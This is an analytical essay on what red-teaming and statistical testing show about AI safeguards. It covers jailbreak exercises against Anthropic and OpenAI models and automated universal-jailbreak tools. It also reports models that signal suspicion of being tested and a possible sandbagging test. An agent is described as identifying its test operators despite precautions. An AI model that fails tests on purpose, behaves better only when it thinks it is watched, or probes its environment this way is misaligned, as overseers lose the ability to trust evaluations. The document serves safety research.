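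Littlewood and colleagues wanted experiments with "tame" attackers to settle such questions. *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) followed with two experiments on how to measure effort and reward. The Chalmers students' times to a breach seemed to follow an exponential distribution, which is some support for a constant rate, but students attacking one system are a narrow sample. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) cites other work by Jonsson with students for the observation that people find flaws quickly once they have spent the time to learn a system. If that is typical, a short test may consist mostly of learning and end just as the testers start to find flaws quickly.

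### Searching for a flaw the attacker already has

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson uses a simple model to argue that defenders of large systems are at a severe disadvantage. He imagines that Windows 2000, then Microsoft's new operating system, contains a million bugs, each of which appears on average once in a billion hours. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer to get a list of informers. He has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian's job is to find the bugs before Paddy does. He has the source code, dozens of people with doctorates and the help of allied governments, which give him ten million hours of testing a year.

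A million bugs that each appear on average once in a billion hours will together produce one appearance every 1,000 hours, so Paddy, the attacker, finds about one bug in his first year. Brian, the defender, tests for ten million hours and finds about 10,000 bugs. But any particular bug takes on average a hundred times that long to appear, so the chance that Brian has found Paddy's bug is only about 1%. Anderson gives these figures as 100,000 bugs and a 10% chance, but those would require 100 million hours of testing a year, ten times what he gives Brian. The corrected figures strengthen his point, since they make Brian even less likely to have found Paddy's bug.

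We can use the same assumptions to calculate how much testing would be enough. If Brian tests for D hours, the chance that he misses a given bug is e^(−D/1,000,000,000). The table also gives the average time Paddy would need to find another bug if Microsoft fixed everything Brian reported and the fixes introduced no new flaws.

| Brian's hours of testing | Bugs he finds | Chance that he has found Paddy's bug | Paddy's average time to a new bug after the fixes |
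|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10,000 | 1% | 1,010 hours |
| 100 million | 95,000 | 9.5% | 1,105 hours |
| 1 billion | 632,000 | 63% | 2,718 hours |
| 3 billion | 950,000 | 95% | about 20,000 hours |

Brian's ten million hours of work and 10,000 repairs add ten hours to Paddy's search. Brian would need three billion hours, or 300 years at his original pace, to be 95% sure of having found Paddy's single bug. The 3 comes from the rule of three. Anderson adds that Microsoft would have stopped reading Brian's reports long before then.

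Anderson considers what might reduce Paddy's advantage. If only one bug in a hundred affects security, Paddy needs a hundred volunteers, or people to trade with on a grey market, to keep finding one a year. But the chance that Brian has already found a given one is still 1%. A single repair can sometimes remove a whole class of bugs. If half the dangerous ones were of one type and a new compiler (the program that turns source code into a runnable program) eliminated them all, Paddy's search would take twice as long. That would achieve far more for Brian's effort than hunting bugs individually. The best solution is to make the part of the system that security depends on so small that testers can find every bug in it. If that part contained only ten dangerous bugs, Paddy would need 100 million hours on average to find one. Anderson doubted that suppliers would build systems this way, because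 strict security makes life harder for the people who write applications, and suppliers compete for those people.

The model assumes that all bugs are equally hard to find and that Paddy and Brian search independently. If a few bugs are much easier to find than the rest, both men will tend to find those first, and Brian's early repairs will hurt Paddy far more than the model predicts. Littlewood and colleagues expect attackers to agree to some extent about which attacks will probably work. The practical questions are how quickly searching uses up the supply of flaws, and what share of the flaws defenders find are ones attackers would have found. Conventional software at least has a record of known flaws, but nobody can answer these questions for a language model by counting bugs, because its weak points lie in an enormous range of possible wordings and do not form a list.

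### What happened to software that people kept searching

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla questioned whether searching for flaws reduces the number left to find at all. Three of the four operating systems he studied showed no convincing decline in the rate of discovery. His data could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a piece of software at a constant rate for long periods. If they do, each repair leaves attackers with about as many flaws to find as before, as in Anderson's model.

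Two years later, in *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter repeated the test on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long put security first and whose changes are all public. If even OpenBSD had not improved, less careful projects presumably hadn't either. They started with a version from May 1998 and followed the system through fourteen later versions, until November 2005. For each of 140 flaws reported in that time, they searched the old code by hand to find the version in which it first appeared. This mattered because the database behind Rescorla's study did not reliably record when a flaw was introduced.

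Of the 140 flaws, 87 had been present from the start. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant decline. But it took at least 2.6 years for half of them to be reported. Ozment and Schechter fitted seven statistical models to the intervals between reports, and only one passed their tests. According to that model, searchers had found about 68% of the original flaws after seven and a half years, leaving about 40 undiscovered. The expected wait for the next report had risen from about 20 days to about 42.

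So searching does seem to deplete the supply of vulnerabilities, though slowly. The effect is larger than Rescorla's data could establish and much larger than Anderson's model would predict. The weakness of the finding is that vulnerability reports do not record how many people examined the software, for how long or with what skill. Ozment and Schechter say a proper measure would have to correct for all of this. If people had spent half as many hours searching in the second half of the study as in the first, a constant rate of discovery per hour would have produced 29 reports in the second half, almost exactly the number there were.

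OpenSSL, a library that much of the internet uses for encryption, shows how large this effect can be. The project received far more attention after researchers discovered a serious flaw called Heartbleed in 2014. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) finds that by the end of 2016 the number of code changes per month had tripled and developers had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. Anyone who judged OpenSSL by its count of known flaws would have thought it was getting worse while it was improving. The study concludes that a low count may only mean that developers are putting little effort into looking for flaws, and that signs of an active, well-run project may be better indicators of security.

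A longer record supports the optimistic reading of OpenBSD, though the problem of unmeasured effort remains. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues, 2022) extended the history to 2020 and added nine years of the Firefox web browser. Shi and colleagues counted 263 OpenBSD flaws, of which 114 came to light after the period of the earlier study, or about eight a year compared with about twenty a year before. They conclude that both products became less vulnerable with age, but that today's developers do not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors. Firefox had almost ten times as many flaws per line of code as OpenBSD, but its flaws had shorter lives on average. They suggest that Firefox's larger developer community may be one reason its flaws were shorter-lived. They could date when a flaw was publicly disclosed and when its repair was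 released, but any such record has a gap because often nobody can know when an attacker first found the flaw.

### The quiet months after release

Records of this kind start slowly. Software engineers expect users to report ordinary bugs fastest just after a release, when the easy ones haven't been found yet. Clark and colleagues tested whether security flaws follow the same pattern. They collected release dates for 700 versions of 38 popular products, including operating systems, browsers and server software, and matched them with public reports of exploitable flaws. For each version, they compared the time from release to the first such report with the time from the first report to the second.

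The first wait was longer than the second in 431 of the 700 versions (62%). If reports arrived at a constant rate, the share should be about half, and if the easy flaws were found first, it should be lower still. The median first wait was 110 days, and individual first waits ranged from one day to more than three years. The typical first wait was about one and a half times as long as the second. Successive releases of a product share much of their code, so the 700 versions are weaker evidence than 700 independent cases would be.

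It is unlikely that the new versions were simply well made, because in 77% of cases the first flaw found in a version was also present in earlier ones. That flaw had gone unreported through at least one earlier release, so it was probably not the easiest to find. Clark and colleagues conclude that attackers need time to become familiar with a product, and that this matters more in the early months than the quality of the code. They also mention other explanations. Finding one flaw may teach people how to find similar ones, the tools built for the first may make the second less work to find, or the first report may attract more attackers to a product that now looks weak.

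The quiet period seems to protect a product only when attackers have to do fresh work. Some versions came out with flaws already disclosed in earlier ones, so attackers had nothing new to learn. When Clark and colleagues include these flaws, the median wait drops from 110 days to 83, and the typical first wait is no longer than the second.

A low number of vulnerabilities found early on can be a poor guide to later years. People found 28 vulnerabilities in Windows XP in its first year. In 2007, when it had been on sale for about six years and Microsoft had repaired a great many flaws, they found 119, about four times as many. The first few months of an AI system's release probably deserve similar caution. The 110-day figure is for conventional software before 2008, and there is no reason to expect attackers on a chatbot to take the same time. Developers would have to measure that time separately,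 with hired testers and after release.

### Two late discoveries

Encryption schemes are a harder test of how much surviving attacks counts as evidence of safety, because their designers publish everything and invite specialists worldwide to attack. SIKE, based on an idea from 2011, was a scheme for agreeing on secret keys that would remain safe even against quantum computers. In 2017 its designers entered it in a public competition run by the US standards agency NIST. In July 2022, after three rounds of scrutiny, NIST kept it for further study. Within weeks, the mathematicians Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a key for the smallest proposed version in about an hour on a single processor core.

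By the formula for trouble-free operation, with its flat prior, eleven years of survival would have given SIKE an 11-in-12 chance of lasting another year. But nothing in those years indicated how bad the break would be. Attackers went from having no practical attack to having one that took an hour, without first cutting the computation from centuries to decades and then to days. The attack relied on a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had published in 1997, long before SIKE existed, in a branch of mathematics that the people attacking the scheme had not thought to use.

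The other case involves a new kind of searcher. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, some of them decades old. One had been in OpenBSD for 27 years, including most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied and all the years that Shi and colleagues added. This does not contradict their finding that reports had declined. A statistical model fitted to past reports estimates how many flaws past searchers would eventually have found, so it leaves out flaws that only a more capable searcher would notice.

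Surviving attacks is evidence of safety only against attackers no more able than those who have already tried. That is often still useful, because most people who would misuse an AI system are less capable than the best testers, and a safeguard that has withstood experts for months will probably stop a novice with the same tools. But an attacker's ability includes everything they can draw on, such as an obscure theorem or a new AI model. Three thousand hours of unaided human testing in 2025 are not equivalent to 3,000 hours of testing by equally skilled people who can use a model from 2026. The evidence therefore gets weaker as attackers' tools improve, even if the system and its record stay the same.

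### Attackers who wait

Someone who has found a flaw may have strong reasons to keep it secret. Anderson describes the head of an American intelligence agency whose staff have just discovered a way into Windows 2000. Reporting it to Microsoft would protect 250 million Americans, but keeping it secret would allow operations against 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese. The agency gets credit for successful operations, while its superiors will probably never hear of the foreign attacks that an early report would have prevented. Small countries have even more reason to stay silent, since they have fewer citizens to protect and more foreigners to spy on.

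An attacker can also wait for a safety assessment to end before changing the system's behaviour. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, October 2026) proves that passing a finite assessment cannot bound what such an attacker does later.

The proof assumes that approval is permanent and that nobody inspects the system afterwards. Neither assumption holds if the developer keeps monitoring the system and can withdraw approval. Singh shows that a suitable monitor, combined with permanent withdrawal of approval, limits how many harmful events can occur beyond the number expected at a chosen reference rate. This limit grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so a hundred times as many tasks would raise it about tenfold. Without such a monitor, the excess can grow in proportion to the number of tasks.

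This guarantee requires a trustworthy record of which tasks ended in harm. Singh assumes the monitor has one, but for a chatbot the record may be late or incomplete. Withdrawing the system also stops its useful work, so a developer needs to decide in advance how much evidence of harm would justify withdrawal.

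## What does testing by hired attackers show before release?

Monitoring can only start once a system is in use, so before release a developer hires people to attack it and records how long they take to succeed.

### How attacks become a measurement

The developer starts with a list of forbidden requests that represents everything the safeguards should block. It recruits attackers and records how skilled they are, what it tells them about the safeguards and how long they work. To avoid disputes later, it also decides before testing how to grade which answers are harmful enough to count. From these records it can plot Clymer and colleagues' curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent.

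With ordinary jailbreaks, the curve climbs one request at a time because each answer takes new work. With a universal jailbreak, it stays near zero for hours and then jumps to the top. The "time to jailbreak" that testers publish is usually the time of that jump. If a tester gives up after 20 hours without finding a jailbreak, the result is "more than 20 hours". Averaging only the successful testers' times makes the system look easier to break than it is.

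Without an agreed grading rule, two sides can look at the same answers and disagree about whether an attack succeeded. Eduard Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that when a researcher claimed to have bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's model Fable 5, the company replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

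The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, measures safeguards by how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply an already public attack on the first system, but more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, to develop a new universal jailbreak for the second. Each attack got its target to answer most of the forbidden questions about biological misuse.

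One time per system is very little data. If times to a break follow an exponential distribution, as the Chalmers students' times seemed to, they vary a great deal by luck. For two equally strong systems, the chance that the second takes at least r times as long to break as the first is 1/(1 + r). For a ratio of 42 that is 2.3%, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. Luck is a little more likely than that figure suggests, because UK AISI has studied more than 30 systems and chose this pair as an illustration. The seven-hour result is much weaker evidence of how strong the second system is in absolute terms. Under the same assumption, the average time to break it could be anywhere from about two hours to nearly 280, at 95% confidence.

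The ten-minute figure also differs in kind from the seven-hour one, because it covers only the time needed to use an attack that somebody else found and excludes the time spent finding it. Once the seven-hour attack is public, the next attacker may also need only minutes, unless the developer blocks it first.

The differences between systems on sale at the same time are nearly as large. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of the institute's red team, reports that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse requests and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Between developers, the time for recent models ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Models whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download are even easier to attack, since an attacker can easily remove the trained refusals and switch off the filters,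 and the developer cannot fix copies it no longer controls.

A single figure for a model's safeguards can mislead badly. A company may truthfully report that its safeguards held for hours against questions about biology, while a user can get forbidden help on another topic much sooner. UK AISI attributes most of this variation to how much effort a company has put into its defences and where it has chosen to deploy them. It also says that categories with few innocent uses may be easier to defend.

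The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The forbidden information these attacks extracted was about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would have given. Every system would therefore have failed a pass-or-fail test, including the one that took 40 times as long to break. Davies calls time to attack "a pretty rough metric", but it distinguishes between systems that would all fail the simpler test.

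### A closed exercise and an open one

Anthropic published a much larger exercise in January 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that check requests and answers and can stop an answer partway through. A language model generates training examples for the filters from a constitution, which is a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, some of them experienced red-teamers, to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind these filters and get it to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers*, reports 183 active participants over two months. The researchers estimated 4,720 hours of attack effort (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) from usage logs, which they calibrated against the participants'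 own reports. The commonly quoted "over 3,000 hours" is the cautious end of that range.

A program graded each answer against a checklist of points that a harmful answer would contain. No participant got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, and none got more than six with full detail. One report looked at first like a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a mistake in the surrounding software, which let through up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) after the filter had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues do not count this against the filters, but a criminal could have exploited it just as well as a filter failure. They conclude that a red team should attack the surrounding software too.

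The attackers found no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours, so by the rule of three the 95% upper bound is one per 1,570 hours of this kind of attack, or one per 1,080 if the low estimate of the hours is right. That bound applies to a prototype that refused far more requests than later versions, not to the filters Sharma and colleagues trained for practical use. Those filters raised refusals on ordinary traffic by an acceptable 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues tested them with automated attacks, and the protected system refused over 95% of the attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone.

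In February 2025 Anthropic opened a demonstration version to the public, with eight levels to pass. *Anthropic develops robust defense against universal jailbreaks*, in the newsletter *Data Points*, mentioned rewards of up to $20,000. Six days after the launch, The Decoder reported that one participant had passed all eight levels, but nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. An unofficial summary of the work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, gives the final results.

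| | Closed exercise | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Active participants | 183 | 339 |
| Duration | Two months | Six days to the first complete pass |
| Estimated attack effort | 4,720 hours | About 3,700 hours by the first complete pass |
| Forbidden tasks | 10 questions | 8 levels |
| Highest reward on offer | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Participants who completed every task | 0 | 4 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

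The results in the two columns are reasonably compatible. If both systems were equally strong and a universal jailbreak took 3,700 hours to find on average, the closed exercise would still have had about a 28% chance of finding none. The demonstration did show that filters of this kind can have a universal jailbreak, contrary to the stronger conclusion some readers will have drawn from the first headline.

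The open exercise also fit most of the effort of the closed one into less than a week. Its participants spent an average of about 11 hours each, compared with 26 in the closed exercise, so it tested more people's ideas but gave each person less time to develop them.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected to the success rule when the closed results appeared, because he thought an attack that worked on only some of the questions would also have shown worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that a novice who wants to make a weapon needs detailed help with nearly every step and cannot check the answers, so an attack that works only occasionally is of little use to them.

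That is a good reason to worry most about universal jailbreaks, but it doesn't show that a system without one is safe. An attacker can use one jailbreak for some of the steps and a second for the rest. The demonstration gives some support to Willison on this point, because at least three of the four people who passed every level did so without an attack that Anthropic counted as universal. An exercise could report both how many requests the best single attack unlocked and how many each tester unlocked by any means.

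*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes the next version of the filters, which refuses only 0.05% of production traffic and needs a fortieth of the computation of the filter used for comparison. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in the detail an unprotected model would give. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about one such attack per 570 hours. This bound is looser than the prototype's because the testers put in fewer hours, and the new filters may well be better.

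In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Bounds from earlier testing do not cover attackers who use such a tool.

### Tests of OpenAI's models in 2026

UK AISI's 2026 results mostly concern help with cyberattacks. In the spring it tested GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks the model carried out as an agent. According to OpenAI, the attack took six hours of expert work to develop. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also gives about six hours for what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. OpenAI changed the safeguards after the jailbreak was found, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version held.

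The seven hours in 2025 were for biology requests and the six hours in 2026 were for cyber requests, so the drop doesn't show that defences weakened. Biology was one of the best-defended categories in 2025. Requests outside it took Davies's team about ten minutes on one model, and if those included cyber requests, six hours would be a considerable improvement.

OpenAI tested the next model, GPT-5.6, far more thoroughly. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in July, reports an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used over 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single processor. Four private red teams also had access to the model for more than a month.

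OpenAI tested the best jailbreak from the automated search on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's capability. The jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks with the early safeguards on, and on 0% after further work.

UK AISI nevertheless found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each reported attack, and the institute expects more testing to turn up similar ones. The 0% result covers only one attack, which the developer had already studied. A customer can infer very little about new attacks from that result, or from OpenAI's statement that its new cyber safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than before. That increase does not mean an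 expert needs ten times as long to get round the safeguards.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of the previous family. Failures therefore fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI says that Astra withstood jailbreaks from earlier testing and that new automated attacks confirmed the gain. Nobody can convert a refusal rate into a number of hours without knowing how quickly an attacker learns from each refusal.

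### Millions of attempts on agents

An AI agent carries out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser, so a successful attack can make it do harmful things as well as say them. In spring 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI and UK AISI held a public competition in which people tried to make agents break their rules. According to the published results, participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents, and more than 60,000 succeeded, or roughly one in 30.

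Even a success rate of one in 30 would give an attacker who made 100 independent attempts about a 97% chance of at least one success. The real attempts were not independent, since some participants were clumsy beginners and others had good reason to repeat whatever had already worked. The figure is best read as the success rate of that group under those rules, not as the failure rate of any agent.

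UK AISI also compared each model's robustness in the competition with its score on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, and found almost no relation. GPQA scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). A developer therefore has little reason to expect its next model to be harder to break just because it is more capable.

### From hours of attack to safety in use

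Hundreds of people spent about 3,700 hours on Anthropic's demonstration before anyone passed all its levels, while a UK AISI expert broke another well-defended system in a little over seven. The systems and questions differed, but hardly enough to explain a factor of 500. The seven hours don't include the two years the institute's red team had already spent doing this work, or the computation it used. The New York Times describes the team's software sending a chatbot thousands of automated prompts, which takes very little expert time. Results in hours can be compared only if each comes with a description of the people and their tools.

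Small teams can miss an attack that a crowd would find. In the public demonstration, four of 339 participants passed every level. A random sample of ten participants would have had about an 11% chance of including any of those four. Professional testers are much better than a random sample, but they often share training and methods, so ten of them are less varied than ten strangers. A product with millions of users will attract some people who think of attacks that no hired team would have thought of.

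Time limits and payment also cut the search short. A skilled tester who could earn $100 an hour elsewhere would lose money by spending more than 150 hours on the attack, even if certain of winning Anthropic's $15,000. With a one-in-ten chance of winning, the limit would be 15 hours. The search also often stops at the first success, because the tester has earned the reward or the institute has its measurement. The developer then knows about one jailbreak but not how many others exist.

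All of this suggests that tests overstate safety, but testers also get access that outsiders lack, which tends to make systems look less safe than they are in use. OpenAI has given UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. It also let the institute read the reasoning of the programs that monitor for misuse, and switched off some safeguards and enforcement so that testers could examine the others separately. For GPT-5.6, testers saw immediately how the filters had classified each attempt, whereas an outsider sees only a refusal and may lose their account after a few more.

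Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (CAISI is the American counterpart of UK AISI) reports a similar arrangement. Direct access to the filters' scores helped the government testers refine their attacks, and long collaboration uncovered more complex weaknesses than single evaluations did. Such access makes sense if the aim is to find and repair as many weaknesses as possible, but it makes the time experts took to develop an attack harder to interpret, because nobody has measured how much longer the same expert would have needed without it. UK AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a comparable attack, which seems right unless the novice can copy an expert's finished attack.

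If hired attackers break a system before release, that is strong evidence that someone with similar skill, tools and access can break it in about the same time. The risk in use also depends on how many people will try to break it and how many will reuse an attack that someone else found.

### Models that may recognise a test

Testing may also overstate a model's safety if the model can tell it is being tested and behaves better than it would with real users.

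Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined GPT-5.5 before release. OpenAI reports that in 22.1% of Apollo's samples, the model's output showed at least moderately clear signs that it suspected a test of its alignment. The figures for early versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex were 17.3% and 11.7%. These figures exclude any suspicions the models didn't put into words, so the true shares could be higher.

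One of Apollo's tests shows how a good score becomes hard to interpret when the model suspects it is being tested. Apollo gave the model a reason to score below 50% on a set of questions, to see whether it would fail on purpose (sandbagging). The model scored 99.6%, but in 52% of these samples it showed signs of suspecting a test, and in some it named the kind of test. When Apollo removed the reason to do badly, the share of samples with signs of suspicion fell to zero. The model may be honest, or it may have recognised a trap, and the score alone doesn't show which.

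Agents can also investigate their surroundings. In April 2026, UK AISI described an experiment in which it ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated test environment. Despite the institute's initial precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

None of this is evidence that a model has refused a jailbreak because it recognised a red team. Such recognition is probably less of a problem in jailbreak tests than in honesty tests, since a hired attacker using the ordinary product sends much the same messages as a real one, while an honesty test needs an invented situation that may look artificial. Filters that run separately from the model are also unaffected by whether it recognises a test. If recognition does change a model's responses, it casts doubt mainly on the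 refusals, because a successful jailbreak still shows that the attack can work.

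## Can a small test forecast failures across millions of requests?

Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a forbidden request once may give a harmful answer on another try. Testers usually still count the one refusal as a success for the safeguards. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions, none worded as a jailbreak, to five models with downloadable weights. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each question once, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6% of its answers were harmful. When it answered each question 10,000 times with random choices, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. A program graded the answers, and even rare grading mistakes add up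 over 10,000 answers. But mistakes alone probably don't explain Llama's 74%, because the same program flagged a much smaller share of the questions for Olmo.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this randomness to forecast failures too rare to show up in a small test. They define a request's elicitation probability as the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Suppose one request would get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and another once in a trillion. A model may refuse both in a test, and a count of failures would then be zero for each.

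### Extending a line from the riskiest requests

The tester measures the elicitation probability p of each of m test requests and converts it into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Here log is the natural logarithm. The score rises with p and has no upper limit as p approaches 1, so extrapolating it can never give a probability above 1.

Let S(ψ) be the share of all requests that score above ψ. By a standard convention, the tester sets this share at 1/(m + 1) for the highest score in the test, 2/(m + 1) for the next, and so on. The tester then plots log S against the score for the ten highest scores and fits a straight line by least squares:

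log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The slope a is negative, because fewer requests reach higher scores. Let Q(n) be the score that one request in n exceeds. At that score S equals 1/n, so

log(1/n) = aQ(n) + b

Since log(1/n) is −log n, rearranging gives

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

Converting the score back to a probability gives e^(−e^(−Q(n))), which is roughly the highest elicitation probability to expect among n requests. Jones and colleagues print the formula for Q(n) with the opposite sign for b, which doesn't follow from the line before it in their paper. The version shown here is from Schwarzer and Niekum's *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026).

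Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other extremes, gives a reason to expect a straight line. The largest values in big samples from many distributions follow one of three patterns. In one of them, the Gumbel pattern, log S falls along a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues offer only a loose argument that elicitation scores should follow this pattern, by analogy with the way a model's errors shrink as its training grows. A better reason to expect a straight line is that it often fits the measured scores.

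In an example with invented numbers, a developer tests 1,000 requests and the model refuses them all. Closer measurement shows that the elicitation probability is above one in a million for 1% of the requests and above one in 10,000 for 0.1%. A line through these two points (a real fit would use ten) has a = −5.68 and b = −19.5.

| Number of requests, n | Score Q(n) | Highest elicitation probability to expect | Source of the figure |
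|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

With the misprinted sign, the forecast for a million requests would be 99.7% instead of about 6.5%.

### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues call the highest elicitation probability among n requests the worst-query risk. It matters most when an attacker can find the request with that probability and keep sending it. If the probability is one in 15, getting a harmful answer would take about 15 tries on average.

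Behaviour frequency is the share of requests whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. The tester forecasts it by finding the n at which the line reaches the threshold and taking 1/n. In the invented example, about one request in 51,000 has an elicitation probability above 1%, but only about one in 2.4 billion would get a harmful answer more often than not.

Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when users send each of n requests once:

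1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If the line in the example holds, the average elicitation probability is about 1.3 in a million. The chance of at least one failure in a million requests is then about 74%, even though the model would probably refuse the worst request on any single try.

By the rule of three, 1,000 refusals out of 1,000 requests would only limit the failure rate to at most three in 1,000, more than 2,000 times the forecast average. The forecast is much lower because it uses the measured probabilities and assumes the line stays straight. About nine-tenths of the forecast risk comes from the riskiest 0.1% of requests, and a test of 1,000 requests contains only about one of those.

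### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tried the method on ten dangerous chemical and nine biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 requests meant to elicit instructions. The researchers split these into small test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests and large sets of 10,000 to 90,000 that stood in for deployment. They measured the elicitation probabilities of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind both, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or of a keyword in it.

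For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the test-set scores, an approach they call the log-normal method. The table gives each method's average error as a factor, converted from a logarithmic scale.

| Quantity forecast | Typical error, straight line | Typical error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | Factor of 47 | Factor of 235 |
| Behaviour frequency | Factor of 6 | Factor of 4,500 |
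| Aggregate risk | Factor of 19 | Factor of 330 |

The log-normal method does badly because its curve depends mostly on ordinary requests, which are a poor guide to the most dangerous ones. Its errors increased when the test sets for behaviour frequency grew from 100 to 1,000 requests, while the straight-line method's errors shrank slightly.

The straight-line forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when it used 900 requests to forecast 90,000. The average error was a factor of 47, so the other 28% of forecasts must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Many of these misses involve probabilities so small that the difference hardly matters, because a model rarely produces one exact sentence. The average absolute error was below two percentage points.

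For a developer, underestimating risk is worse than overestimating it. The straight-line method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases and the log-normal method in 72%. An unbiased method would underestimate it in about half.

In a smaller experiment that came closer to real misuse, Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku answer each of 10,000 requests at least 100 times and counted the answers that contained the keyword anywhere. The forecasts of worst-query risk were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with a factor of three when the highest probability in the test was used as the forecast. When no test request had an elicitation probability above 50% but a later one did, the method forecast this 75% of the time.

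None of these experiments reached a million requests. The aggregate-risk forecasts went up to 500,000, but the researchers built those sets by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000 requests. A forecast for a billion requests would depend on the line staying straight far beyond the range anyone has checked.

### Requests that the test does not contain

Like the formulas for trouble-free use, the method requires test requests and real requests to come from the same distribution. The experiments were designed to meet this condition, and the simulated attackers did not adapt. One model wrote all the requests for a given substance from a fixed instruction and, unlike a real attacker, was not shown which ones had failed.

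Schwarzer and Niekum show that the forecast error has three main sources. Chance variation in the ten highest scores usually makes the forecast slightly too high. If the true relationship is curved, the forecast may be too high or too low. Even without adaptation, a small test can also miss a rare but dangerous kind of request that appears in deployment, which makes the forecast too low, perhaps by a great deal.

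A small test can miss a rare kind of prompt that later appears in deployment. In one example, a game in which a model must keep a password secret, only 0.32% of the prompts are strong attacks that a program has optimised against the model. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. The model's responses to ordinary prompts provide almost no evidence of how it will respond to the optimised ones, so a better forecasting formula would not help.

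Schwarzer and Niekum then tried the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, where the unwanted behaviour was a reply that begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models they tested, the opposite of the tendency that Jones and colleagues found. The most likely explanation is that requests typed by thousands of people vary far more than requests one model writes from one instruction. They tested only one mild behaviour on small test sets, but the result is evidence against treating the 34% figure as a safety margin.

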